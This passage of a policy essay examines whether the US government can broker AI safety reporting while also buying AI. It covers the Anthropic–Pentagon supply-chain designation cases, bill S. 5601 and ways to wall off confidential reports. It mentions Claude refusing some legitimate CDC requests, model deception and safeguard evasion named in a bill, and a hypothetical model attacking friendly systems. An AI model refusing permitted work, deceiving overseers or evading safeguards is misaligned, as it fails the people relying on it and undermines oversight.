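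In May the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, but a month later the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could still exclude the company. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure.

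The two courts drew opposite lessons from an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem and that nothing suggested the CDC was dissatisfied. The appeals court did not consider it relevant whether Anthropic meant any harm, and it treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might also refuse during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

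The Pentagon's concern is serious, because a model that stops working during an operation could get people killed. A buyer must be able to act on what it knows about a product's limits. But if officials can later use a safeguard's refusal of a legitimate request to help justify labeling its developer a security risk, developers will be more careful about what they tell officials. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made a related argument to the court in October. They said companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

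The appeals court's account of the dispute is less worrying for a broker. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the Pentagon acted because contract negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. If so, other developers might conclude that they should be careful about refusing the Pentagon's terms but can still report flaws safely. The distinction may not reassure them much, since Anthropic refused the terms partly because of what its tests had shown.

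In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

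### Reporting as a condition of sale

A large customer can make suppliers disclose problems they would rather keep quiet. On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, S. 5601, that would require such disclosure. It would apply to companies that have or want Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The companies would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or to use a model from a company that had.

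These contractors would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and protect their models from theft or tampering. They would also have to report known or suspected security incidents, such as espionage or sabotage. They would submit all this with any bid for a contract and certify it again at least every 90 days. If they learned of an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform Congress's armed services committees.

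Because the rules would apply to every large supplier, a developer that reported an incident would have less reason to fear looking worse than competitors who kept quiet. But the reports would go to the Pentagon while it was deciding whom to buy from, which gives companies a reason to interpret "material incident" narrowly. And as The Vanguard USA describes the bill, no other developer would receive the reports, so an urgent warning to the Pentagon might never reach a competitor with the same weakness.

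S. 5601 is mostly about spies and insiders. An earlier bill from Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) would more clearly cover the behaviour of models, including deception and attempts to evade safeguards that the contractor had not already disclosed. The 72-hour rule in S. 5601 might cover the worst of this behaviour, since it applies to any development that poses an acute risk.

Other proposals put less pressure on companies. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, wanted the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance for contractors on insider threats. A draft of the House defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, with some protection for people who make disclosures, though *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls other details vague. By October, S. 5601 had gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee but was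 not law.

### Can a customer also be a neutral broker?

A government that brokers safety research wants developers to describe what their products do badly. When that government is also a customer looking for good terms and a product that does what it asks, developers may suspect that officials will use their safety reports to bargain over a contract or to choose a competitor.

A government that buys from developers has some advantages as a broker. It has a strong reason to learn how the models it depends on fail, and its own use of them may reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Companies hoping for contracts may also attend meetings they would otherwise skip.

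The quarrel with Anthropic did not stop all cooperation. The company kept its testing agreement with CAISI, and Lin found that the government was still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic while defending the designation in court. Testers and military buyers can evidently have different relationships with the same company. However, Trump's order applied to every federal agency, so moving a broker from one department to another would not protect it from a president who was angry with a developer.

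It would be most useful to keep developers' confidential safety reports separate from buying decisions. CAISI helps the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies might buy. It could give buyers the results of standard tests that every supplier takes, and withhold anything a developer had told it in confidence. Buyers could still act on flaws they found themselves. Different staff would need to read the reports and advise on contracts, since an official who has read a confidential report cannot forget it when advising a buyer.

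Some bills would further separate the government's roles as buyer and reviewer of AI models, while others would bring them closer together. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would then both buy models and help decide whether their developers could sell them to anyone else. A developer in a contract dispute with the department might reasonably worry that the dispute would affect its next review.

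The ROOT CAUSE Act, another House bill, offers a better model for a broker. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The National Transportation Safety Board works similarly, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. The new board would be less independent, because it would sit inside the agency that protects civilian government networks. It would also study incidents only after they happened.

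Any separation needs an exception for emergencies. If CAISI learned in confidence that a model the military was using could suddenly start attacking friendly systems, it could not keep this from the Pentagon. But it could first give the developer a short deadline to warn its customers, perhaps the 72 hours in S. 5601. If the developer missed the deadline, CAISI could tell the Pentagon which model to stop using and why, without handing over the rest of the report.
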